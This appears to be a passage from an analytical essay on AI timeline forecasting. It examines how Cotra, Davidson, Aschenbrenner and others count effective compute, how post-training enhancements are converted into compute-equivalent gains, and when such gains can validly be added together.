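The anchor with the most weight is 10³³ FLOP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so at Cotra's rates $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The remaining 6 orders of magnitude would take 15 years at 0.4 a year, so this anchor would be reached in about 2040. The median for the whole mixture is later because other anchors require more compute.

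In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, and some of her corrections were to starting values. A newer chip gave two to three times as much compute per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply to a factor of 6 to 14, or about one order of magnitude, before counting any changes to growth rates.

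### Which parameter went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander asks why Cotra's forecast, which got so much right, now looks about twenty years too late. He thinks this is mostly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but Alexander, using figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI, puts the growth at 200%, or a factor of 3. Over four years, efficiency would grow about threefold at Cotra's rate and 81-fold at Alexander's.

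Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a simple benchmark. This made the estimate more conservative, though Hernandez and Brown already thought it was conservative and argued that new capabilities might represent a hundredfold gain in efficiency or more. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

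Alexander seems to misstate the forecast he compares with actual growth. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her work in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. But 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth in physical compute, and Cotra's own rates multiply to about 7 a year before 2025 and 2.5 a year afterwards. Her forecast was therefore not far off for the early 2020s, but it is badly wrong from 2025, when she expected the rapid growth to end.

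Cotra's error on algorithmic progress was only slightly larger than her error on physical compute, measured by the time needed to reach the 10³³ anchor from 2025. At her rates, this takes 15 years. Correcting algorithmic progress alone cuts it to 8 years, correcting physical compute alone cuts it to about 9, and correcting both cuts it to 6. The 8-year result supports Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, but he goes too far when he writes that it was "where all the action was".

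Other forecasters made the opposite mistake. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. The median forecast for efficiency on ImageNet was a doubling every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra's rate. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date moved later, to about 2090, mainly because of their forecasts for spending and chip prices. The $35 million forecast had already proved too low when Hadshar published in July 2023.

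Cotra counts algorithmic progress from 2020, so her estimate of the compute required has to assume that year's algorithms. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander relays in *Open Thread 422*, objects that her allowance for the inefficiency of artificial networks came largely from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, nothing ties the requirement to 2020, and the count of algorithmic gains has no fixed starting year. At half an order of magnitude a year, moving the starting year by twenty years changes the requirement by 10 orders of magnitude.

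### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy is mainly about how long AI will take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to doing all of them. He keeps Cotra's three growth terms. His best guess is that the 20% level takes 10³² FLOP and the 100% level 10³⁶, both with 2020 algorithms, which is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. He thinks anything from 1 to 8 is plausible.

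The estimate of 4 orders of magnitude is a compromise between weak pieces of evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, so the gap would be about 5 orders. Comparisons with human brains suggest a smaller gap. A brain that is 10% bigger is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so, "extrapolating heroically", a brain ten times as big would add 120. A model ten times as large may need a hundred times the training compute, or 2 orders. But the gap could exceed 5 orders if the hardest tasks require training with months between an action and its result.

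In a simplified version of the model, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still raise the share of the world's AI chips that they use for a single run. Growth then falls to about 0.4. At an average of 0.5, crossing 4 orders takes 8 years. Unlike a simple count, the full model has AI take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up its own growth. More realistic limits on human investment raise the 8 years to 12, and automation cuts that to 5. Davidson then varied all the uncertain inputs and got a median of about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than a year and a 10% chance of more than 12. The model's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives with the same assumptions about how much compute AGI needs.

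Davidson's definition of software covers every improvement in algorithms for training AI, so in principle it could include many post-training methods, but the rate he uses does not reflect them. He follows Cotra in assuming that software doubles every 2.5 years, although the doubling time was one or two years in most measurements he knew of. He notes that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by 2 to 5 years.

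Crox reran this model in 2025 with growth of about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and with a lower compute requirement. Alexander reports that it then gave AGI in 2030, as though the faster growth explained the whole change. By itself, the faster growth moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's assumptions, this implied that full automation needs 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. That removes almost 4 orders of magnitude, about as much as four years of growth at the faster rate, but it depends on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

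### A yearly rate for post-training

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give post-training its own rate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that effective compute from pretraining grows over tenfold a year. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a summary of their argument, splits this into 4.5-fold from training compute and threefold from algorithmic efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse add another factor of 3 a year for what they call post-training enhancements. These include tool use, better prompts, synthetic data, generating several answers and selecting one, and scaffolding (software around a model that has it plan, call tools and try again). The total is at least 30-fold a year, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 1 from pretraining alone.

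The extra factor of 3 rests on little evidence. It is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nearly all the enhancements in the research they cite date from 2022 and 2023. Such a short burst of discoveries in a new field is weak evidence for a steady annual rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that effective compute probably grew by closer to ten million-fold when post-training is included, and that most of the enhancements came between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

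Alexander sees much less there. He accepts only one recent break in trend, the arrival around 2024 of models that spend more compute on each answer, and he thinks it was probably too small to show on a scale of orders of magnitude. If post-training adds a factor of 3 every year, the total over four years is 1.9 orders of magnitude, which would be easy to see on that scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) falls between these views. It projects a 27-fold gain in training efficiency by the end of 2026, based on threefold annual growth, and separately discusses post-training as a cheap way to improve capabilities, including for developers with few resources.

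MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about how fast research would accelerate once AI systems could do it, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of the compute that AGI needs. The growth rates determine how quickly total AI research effort would rise.

### Effective compute in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. The group notes that Davidson, and later Epoch AI in its GATE model, used Cotra's method to set the compute requirement. Its own forecasters instead extrapolate the measured trend in AI models' time horizons to the point where AI could automate coding. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Alexander reports the forecasters' guess that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it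 could seriously accelerate its own development.

A performance trend is easier to check than an analogy with evolution, but the forecasters have to extend the trend a long way. The benchmark's longest tasks took people about 16 hours, so the forecast relies on a hypothetical version with much longer tasks.

In the group's model, effective compute grows 10,000-fold, or 4 orders of magnitude, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 2.4 years after GPT-4. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander cites, training compute and algorithmic efficiency would supply only 2.5 orders in that time. Adding a factor of 3 a year for post-training raises this to 3.6. The 4 orders therefore very likely include post-training, although unusually fast gains in pretraining efficiency could also explain the difference. Another sign that post-training is included is that one of the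 group's forecasters contrasted effective compute with "pure compute scaling" and treated it as interchangeable with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which responds to anything that raises benchmark scores. Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 orders leaves out unhobbling, so comparing it with these 4 does not show that GPT-5 had covered most of the distance.

### How far the totals diverge

The table shows each forecast in orders of magnitude, with its yearly rate extended over four years. The rate for Davidson is the average without AI automation, and the rate for the AI Futures Project is the one implied by GPT-4 and GPT-5.

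| Forecast | Gains in the total | Orders per year | Four-year total | How it sets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, *Draft report on AI timelines* | Spending, chip prices, algorithms | About 0.8 until 2025, then 0.4 | 1.6 (after 2025) | Analogies with brains and evolution |
| Davidson, Open Philanthropy | The same, plus AI's own contribution to research | 0.7, falling to 0.4 | 2.0 | Cotra's method, plus a gap of 4 orders between 20% and 100% of tasks |
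| Aschenbrenner | Training compute, algorithms | 1.0 | 4.0 | Comparison with the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Training compute, algorithms, post-training | 1.5 | 5.9 (4.0 without post-training) | No compute requirement |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | A single total, very likely with post-training | About 1.7 | 6.6 | Extrapolated time horizon |

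At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates, including post-training raises the gain over four years from 10,000-fold to about 800,000-fold. The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster sets the requirement. With a fixed target such as Cotra's 10³³ FLOP, which was 6 orders of magnitude away in 2025, the larger gain brings the date forward from 2031 to 2029. A forecaster who expects another leap as big as the last one has to measure both leaps in the same way. If post-training added 1.9 orders to the last leap and will add 1.9 to the next, the date stays the same. It changes only if the forecaster counts post-training in the next leap but not the last one, or if the pace of post-training gains has changed.

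Tadepalli's model of AI research, published in October 2026, treats gains in capability and efficiency separately instead of adding them into one total. Capability gains let AI take over more kinds of research task, while efficiency gains get more work out of each unit of compute on the tasks it already does. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and human researchers only if both improve fast enough. A sum of orders of magnitude counts an order from any source the same, so it assumes that more of one gain can make up for less of the other. In Tadepalli's simulations, such an acceleration occurs 49% of the time, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

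## How is a post-training gain expressed as an amount of compute?

To add post-training to a count of orders of magnitude, a forecaster has to state its benefit in the same unit as the other factors. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to do this for more than a dozen techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Aschenbrenner took his typical gain of 5 to 30 times from their survey. They apply the compute-equivalent gain, which other researchers use for improvements in pretraining, to changes made after pretraining.

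### From a score to a multiple of compute

Take a model trained with compute C, give it an enhancement such as a web browser or a better prompt, and record its benchmark score. Then find C′, the compute that would train an ordinary model to the same score without the enhancement. The gain is

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Both models should split their compute between parameters and data in the best way, since otherwise part of the ratio comes from wasteful training.

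Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger model without it. One case came from Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 tested GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 7,500 problems with correct solutions. For the enhancement, the model wrote 100 solutions to each of those problems, and they trained a copy of the model, the verifier, to judge which were right. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the one the verifier rated highest became its answer.

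With a verifier, a version of GPT-3 with between 6 and 7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for the smaller model and 3.15 × 10²³ for the larger:

C′ / C > 3.15 × 10²³ / 1.2 × 10²² ≈ 26

The verifier was therefore worth at least 1.4 orders of magnitude on this benchmark. This is a lower bound because the smaller model with the verifier outscored the larger model without it, so an ordinary model would have to be even larger to match it.

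Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the compute used for pretraining, but answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before, half for writing the solutions and half for rating them. The compute needed for an answer is proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model with its verifier used seven or eight times as much compute per question as the large model it outperformed. The compute-equivalent gain includes the compute saved in training but not the extra compute used to answer questions.

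When they could find no such pair of models, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated C′ from the rate at which scores rise with compute. If a benchmark score rises by b points for each order of magnitude of training compute, an enhancement that adds s points is worth

s / b orders of magnitude

Hunter Lightman and colleagues, for example, improved a verifier by having people check every step of its training solutions instead of automatically checking only the final answer. This added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute, or 2.3 orders of magnitude more, scored 20 points higher. The slope b, estimated from only these two models, was therefore 20 / 2.3 = 8.7 points per order. At that rate, the better feedback was worth 8 / 8.7 = 0.92 orders of pretraining compute, or a factor of about 8.

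### Gains and costs across fourteen techniques

The table gives estimates from Davidson and colleagues. The one-time cost is the compute for fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute. The running cost is the compute per answer, as a multiple of what the model used before the enhancement.

| Kind | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer) | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
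| Tools | Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Tools | Looking up similar text while predicting | almost none to 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | 2 to over 26 | none | 5× to 50× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | Searching a tree of possible thoughts | not enough data | none | 100× |
| Scaffolding | Agent that tests and revises its code (LATS) | over 10 | none | 80× |
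| Answer selection | Verifier that rates 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| Answer selection | Step-by-step feedback for a verifier | 8 | 0.001% | 1× |
| Answer selection | Choosing among thousands of programs (AlphaCode) | 6 | 0.45% | under 2× |
| Fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned science and mathematics text | 5 to over 67 | 10% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning data | Imitating a larger model's explanations (Orca) | 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
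| Fine-tuning data | Coding puzzles that the model writes and solves | over 22 | 0.04% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning data | Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | none to over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the gains are above 5 and several are above 20, so Aschenbrenner's range of 5 to 30, or 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, is a reasonable summary. But the numbers partly depend on which model sizes were available for comparison. Google trained PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the largest version is about 9 times the size of the middle one and 67 times the size of the smallest. The largest GPT-3 is 13, 26 or 130 times the size of some smaller versions. These same factors recur in the table as lower bounds.

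The estimated gains are probably biased upwards, because researchers prefer to report benchmarks on which their technique does well and are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together give a fair idea of the usual benefit.

The one-time compute costs are low. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4, so an enhancement using 1% of the pretraining compute would cost $500,000, and one using 0.01% would cost $5,000. These figures exclude human labour, which can cost more than the compute. Lightman's team collected 800,000 judgements of individual reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

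A large gain doesn't always advance the best models. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from the outputs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched the ChatGPT of the time, which had taken perhaps ten times as much compute to train. This technique requires a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot improve the strongest one. A forecast of the leading models' capabilities should therefore exclude gains from it.

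Davidson and colleagues conclude that enhancements can cheaply replace one or two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, at least on particular benchmarks. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites their work for the more modest claim that enhancements are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of scaling. The two claims are compatible because, by Aschenbrenner's count, each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 added 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, so one or two orders amount to roughly one generation. *Training Compute Thresholds* also proposes that a regulator setting a limit on training compute could add a safety margin, stated in equivalent pretraining compute, for enhancements not yet invented.

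### Why raters preferred a model with a hundredth of the parameters

The largest multiplier in Aschenbrenner's essay, more than 100, comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked model outputs, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model rated highly. On prompts mostly from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

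The result itself is solid. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when the untuned model had a helpful prompt. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The tuning took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, which is small but about five times the share that Davidson and colleagues estimate from token counts.

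This comparison doesn't show that tuning multiplies effective compute by 100. One reason is that the ratio is between parameter counts, and it matches the ratio of training compute only because both versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The definition of compute-equivalent gain also requires both models to have a good balance of parameters and tokens, and neither did. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla scaling law, which implies that a developer with the large model's compute should have used almost four times as many tokens and fewer parameters. A developer with the small model's compute should have used about a third as many tokens and more parameters.

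The bigger problem is using raters' preference as the score. The tuning was designed to increase that preference, whereas pretraining only teaches a model to predict text. Ouyang and colleagues say in their opening sentence that bigger language models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. The slope b in the formula s / b is therefore close to zero, so almost any improvement converts to an enormous amount of compute.

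Two of the researchers competed to find an opening text that would get the untuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, each spending an hour on the search. According to Davidson and colleagues, the resulting prompt improved the model's ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. An hour's work on a prompt is obviously not equivalent to two orders of magnitude of compute in general. Davidson and colleagues use the same scale for their figure of over 3,900, which multiplies a factor of 30 for the demonstrations by 130 for the preference training, and they call the measure overly optimistic.

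The gain is much smaller or negative on other measures. Tuned models were more truthful, but reinforcement learning lowered scores on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of common sense and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning, although reading comprehension and translation remained below GPT-3's level. They say that tuning is a better investment than a larger model "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". Aschenbrenner also limits his claim, describing the 100-fold equivalence as one of rater preference. The equivalence is good evidence that tuning makes a model far more useful, but a forecaster should not count it as two orders of magnitude when adding up gains.

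### Agents built on a single GPT-4

A better way to isolate the effect of post-training is to keep the base model fixed. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one or answering hard science questions using the internet. Each agent consisted of a model and a program that let the model run a command, see the result and choose its next step. An agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point more tokens no longer helped.

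With METR's simplest program, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in March 2023 reached about 20%, and the update of June 2023 reached 30%. METR then gave the program tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a model on about 9,000 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised success to 38%.

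Aschenbrenner gives the series as 5%, 20% and "nearly 40%", and attributes the last step to better post-training, tools and scaffolding. He leaves out the 30% for the June update, which shows that OpenAI's post-training brought roughly 25 of the 33 points. The remaining 8 came from METR's own tools and scaffolding, a gain that is not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agent programs did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. The study is therefore strong evidence that tuning a base model helps, but weak evidence that adding scaffolding to a tuned model does. However, METR tried only a few techniques and expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

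The rise from 5% to 38% is a nearly eightfold increase in success rate, not in compute. METR's comparison between models is more useful for estimating compute. It found that OpenAI's post-training improved its best agent's performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did. Davidson and colleagues guess that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If so, the post-training was equivalent to about one order of magnitude of training compute on these tasks. METR did not make this conversion, and it is loose because the two models probably differ in more than compute. A strict estimate would require testing base models larger than GPT-4 to find how large one must be to succeed on 30% of the tasks without post-training.

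The comparison is biased in both directions. METR spent only a day or two getting the base model to behave like an agent, so 5% is probably too low. It also chose tasks on which it expected current agents to differ, which exaggerates the gaps between them. But it put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents and may have made GPT-3.5 look worse than necessary. That would overstate the step between the two models and make the post-training gain look too small in comparison.

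### Chain of thought and longer context

Aschenbrenner equates chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, with a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. Davidson and colleagues' main estimate is similar. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's performance more than a ninefold increase in size did. The gains on other mathematics benchmarks were smaller.

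They doubted this estimate because the largest PaLM had trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, so chain of thought would have been worth less compute. They therefore made a second estimate from published results for models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, whose size and training data were probably better matched. On seven benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times the compute, or 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude instead of almost 1. Part of the drop is due to the benchmarks, which involve less of the mathematics and symbol manipulation where chain of thought helps most.

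The method failed on an eighth benchmark, AQuA, which did involve mathematics. The larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the slope b was negative and the formula gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% loss of compute. Yet reasoning step by step had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

The benefit also depends on the size of the model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that chain of thought helped with arithmetic problems only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Suppose the gain for a 100-billion-parameter model is a tenfold multiplier, so that with chain of thought it performs as well as a model with ten times the compute does without it. A model with a tenth of the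 compute wouldn't necessarily match the 100-billion-parameter model's original performance by using chain of thought, because a model that small might not benefit at all. Davidson and colleagues note that measuring a gain by the compute it adds and by the compute it saves gives the same result only if the benefit is the same at every scale.

Aschenbrenner gives no multiplier for lengthening a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 up to 32,000 at release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro more than a million. He argues that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant material can beat a much larger one with 4,000, and calls this "effectively a large compute efficiency gain".

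The nearest measurement in the survey is of a system that looks up text similar to what the model is predicting. On one collection of web text, a 172-million-parameter model with this system predicted better than an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters, a gain of at least 8x. The gain was 43x on Wikipedia articles, but there was almost no gain on two other datasets. Extra text helps when it contains information relevant to the prediction, so the multiplier depends at least as much on the text as on the model.

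### When no amount of pretraining would do

One of Aschenbrenner's examples of long context can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, even in principle. Given a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into it about as well as a person with the same materials. Pretraining a larger model on the same internet text would not teach it Kalamang, so the formula has no value for C′. The same is true when a task depends on a company's internal documents or a private codebase.

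Agents often lack a baseline for this comparison, because a bare language model cannot run a program, read the error message and try again. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no compute-equivalent gain for most scaffolding. They make an exception for LATS, an agent that writes code, tests it and searches for a better version. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a bare model can also attempt. For tasks that bare models cannot attempt, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent with another. This would measure how much better one scaffold is than another, but not how much scaffolding adds to a bare model.

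Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in remote worker depends heavily on post-training gains. He cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, on which GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14% to 23% with the scaffolding of the agent Devin. Nobody can say whether that gain is equivalent to one order of magnitude of compute or five without a curve showing how unscaffolded models improve on SWE-bench with scale.

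Even where a curve exists, extending it can give implausible results. Google's Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on technical text. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, so the fine-tuning was equivalent to more than 67 times the compute. To estimate the exact gain, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute, and got 1,700. When Minerva also took the most common of many answers, the estimate rose to 1.2 million, or 6.1 orders of magnitude. That exceeds Aschenbrenner's best guess for four years of growth in compute and algorithms together. On GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, the same two techniques were equivalent to 6 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of these results implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is wrong.

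### Estimates since 2023

An S-shaped curve is more sensible than a straight line because no score can go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fits one to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then uses it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, it would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the likely base for o1. Other benchmarks and models, including some from Anthropic, give gains of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10 times.

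Other difficulties remain even with the better curve. Models that write more before answering tend to show larger gains, so each estimate holds only for a given length of reasoning. Outsiders also have to guess which ordinary model a reasoning model was built on. Epoch AI warns that a very large gain may correspond to a "purely fictional" training run, because the world doesn't have enough text to pretrain an ordinary model at that scale.

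Controlled experiments would avoid some of the guesswork. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, with and without certain design improvements, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss on web text. Because the models were otherwise matched, the compute ratio measures the effect of the improvements. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from a better prompt or access to a web browser, so similar experiments on post-training would need to compare benchmark scores at several model sizes. Davidson and colleagues called for such experiments in 2023.

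Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists only three public estimates for post-training: the 2023 survey, the figure of about 10 for early reasoning models, and Anthropic's informal guess of threefold a year. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to establish a trend. The review's best guess is that better methods and data, in pretraining and post-training together, cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If those rates held for four years, the gain would be 4 orders of magnitude, with a range from 1.2 to 6.8.

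## When is it valid to add the gains together?

Adding orders of magnitude gives a correct total only under three conditions. Each gain must be the same factor at every amount of training compute. The gains must not overlap, so that a developer who already has one still gets the full benefit of the next. Every factor must also refer to the same kind of performance, since a tenfold gain in predicting text and a tenfold gain in answering science questions do not make a hundredfold gain in either. None of the forecasters discussed so far has shown that their gains meet all three conditions.

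### When a better method changes the slope

On a log-log chart of loss against compute, a method that saves the same share of compute everywhere shifts the line sideways. The gap between the old and new lines is the same number of orders of magnitude at any loss, so one value of A describes it. Epoch AI notes that the usual definition of effective compute assumes this constant gap. If the new method also makes the line steeper, the gap widens as compute grows.

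A short derivation shows by how much. Suppose the old method follows the power law

L = L₀ × (C / C₀)^−a

where L₀ is the loss at some reference compute C₀. The new method is no better at C₀, but its exponent is 10% larger:

L = L₀ × (C / C₀)^−1.1a

To match a run of the new method with compute C, the old method needs a larger amount, C_old. Setting the two losses equal cancels L₀ and a, and leaves

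C_old / C₀ = (C / C₀)^1.1

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

C_old / C = (C / C₀)^0.1

The gain is 1 at C₀, so a test at that scale would show no benefit. It rises to 3.2 at 10⁵ times C₀ and to 10 at 10¹⁰ times C₀. The result is the same if L stands for the loss above a fixed floor.

In orders of magnitude, effective compute becomes log C + 0.1 × log(C / C₀). The second term looks like algorithmic efficiency, but it depends on C. If compute grows by 5 orders, effective compute grows by 5.5. The extra half order can't be credited to either input alone, because it requires both the new method and the new compute. If the growth were spread evenly over ten years, an outside observer would see what looked like steady algorithmic progress of 0.05 orders a year, even if nobody had invented anything since the first day.

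The total of 5.5 is still correct, but it is a mistake to treat the two terms as separate trends and assume one continues after the other has slowed.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The 10% was an arbitrary choice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT, measured a real difference in slope between transformers and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that most language models used before 2017. The researchers trained both kinds on the same web text, at sizes from under 2 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted a power law to the loss above a floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. It was 0.089 for a transformer with several components put back to their older versions, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

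An exponent of 0.093 is 39% larger than one of 0.067, so by the derivation above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In small runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the MIT researchers take as the compute frontier of 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain from the switch to an early transformer alone is a factor of 352.

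The other gain that depends on scale is the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and data, a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 frontier. Multiplying the two scale-dependent gains by the factor of 2.6 from changes that help at any scale gives a total of about 3,360 for 2012 to 2023, revised down from 6,930. The two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of that total, measured in orders of magnitude.

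The measured rate of progress can depend on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Take a series of mixture-of-experts transformers (in which only part of the network processes each token), each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

This matters for Aschenbrenner's comparison because GPT-2 and GPT-4 are both transformers. The language-model trend he cites starts in 2012, so part of it may reflect transformers' growing lead over LSTMs, which is irrelevant to a count starting from GPT-4.

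Scale dependence also matters if compute growth slows. Forethought's 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, doubling about every 7 months. Had every run stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved 155-fold, or 2.2 orders, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. If scale-dependent gains dominate, the "slow slog" that Aschenbrenner expects after spending levels off would be slower than a sum of independent trends implies.

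### A long way from small runs to the frontier

The weakness of this evidence is that the experiments used far less compute than the training runs the conclusion is about. The MIT runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those for the LSTM stayed below 10¹⁷. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI objects that inferring gains at 10²³ FLOP from these runs means "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and that the way gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales.

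The fits are very good within the measured range, so random scatter is less of a concern than error in the slopes. Even a small error in slope has a large effect when extrapolated this far. If the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay as measured but the difference between the two exponents changes by 25% in either direction, the total moves from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, a range of 2.7 to 4.6 orders of magnitude. The LSTM's slope is probably the less certain of the two, because few people ever tuned LSTMs for large runs and better settings might have made them scale better.

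The error could also go the other way, because the MIT researchers treat a mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. Some important gains therefore seem to grow with scale, though it is much less certain how much of the past decade's progress they account for.

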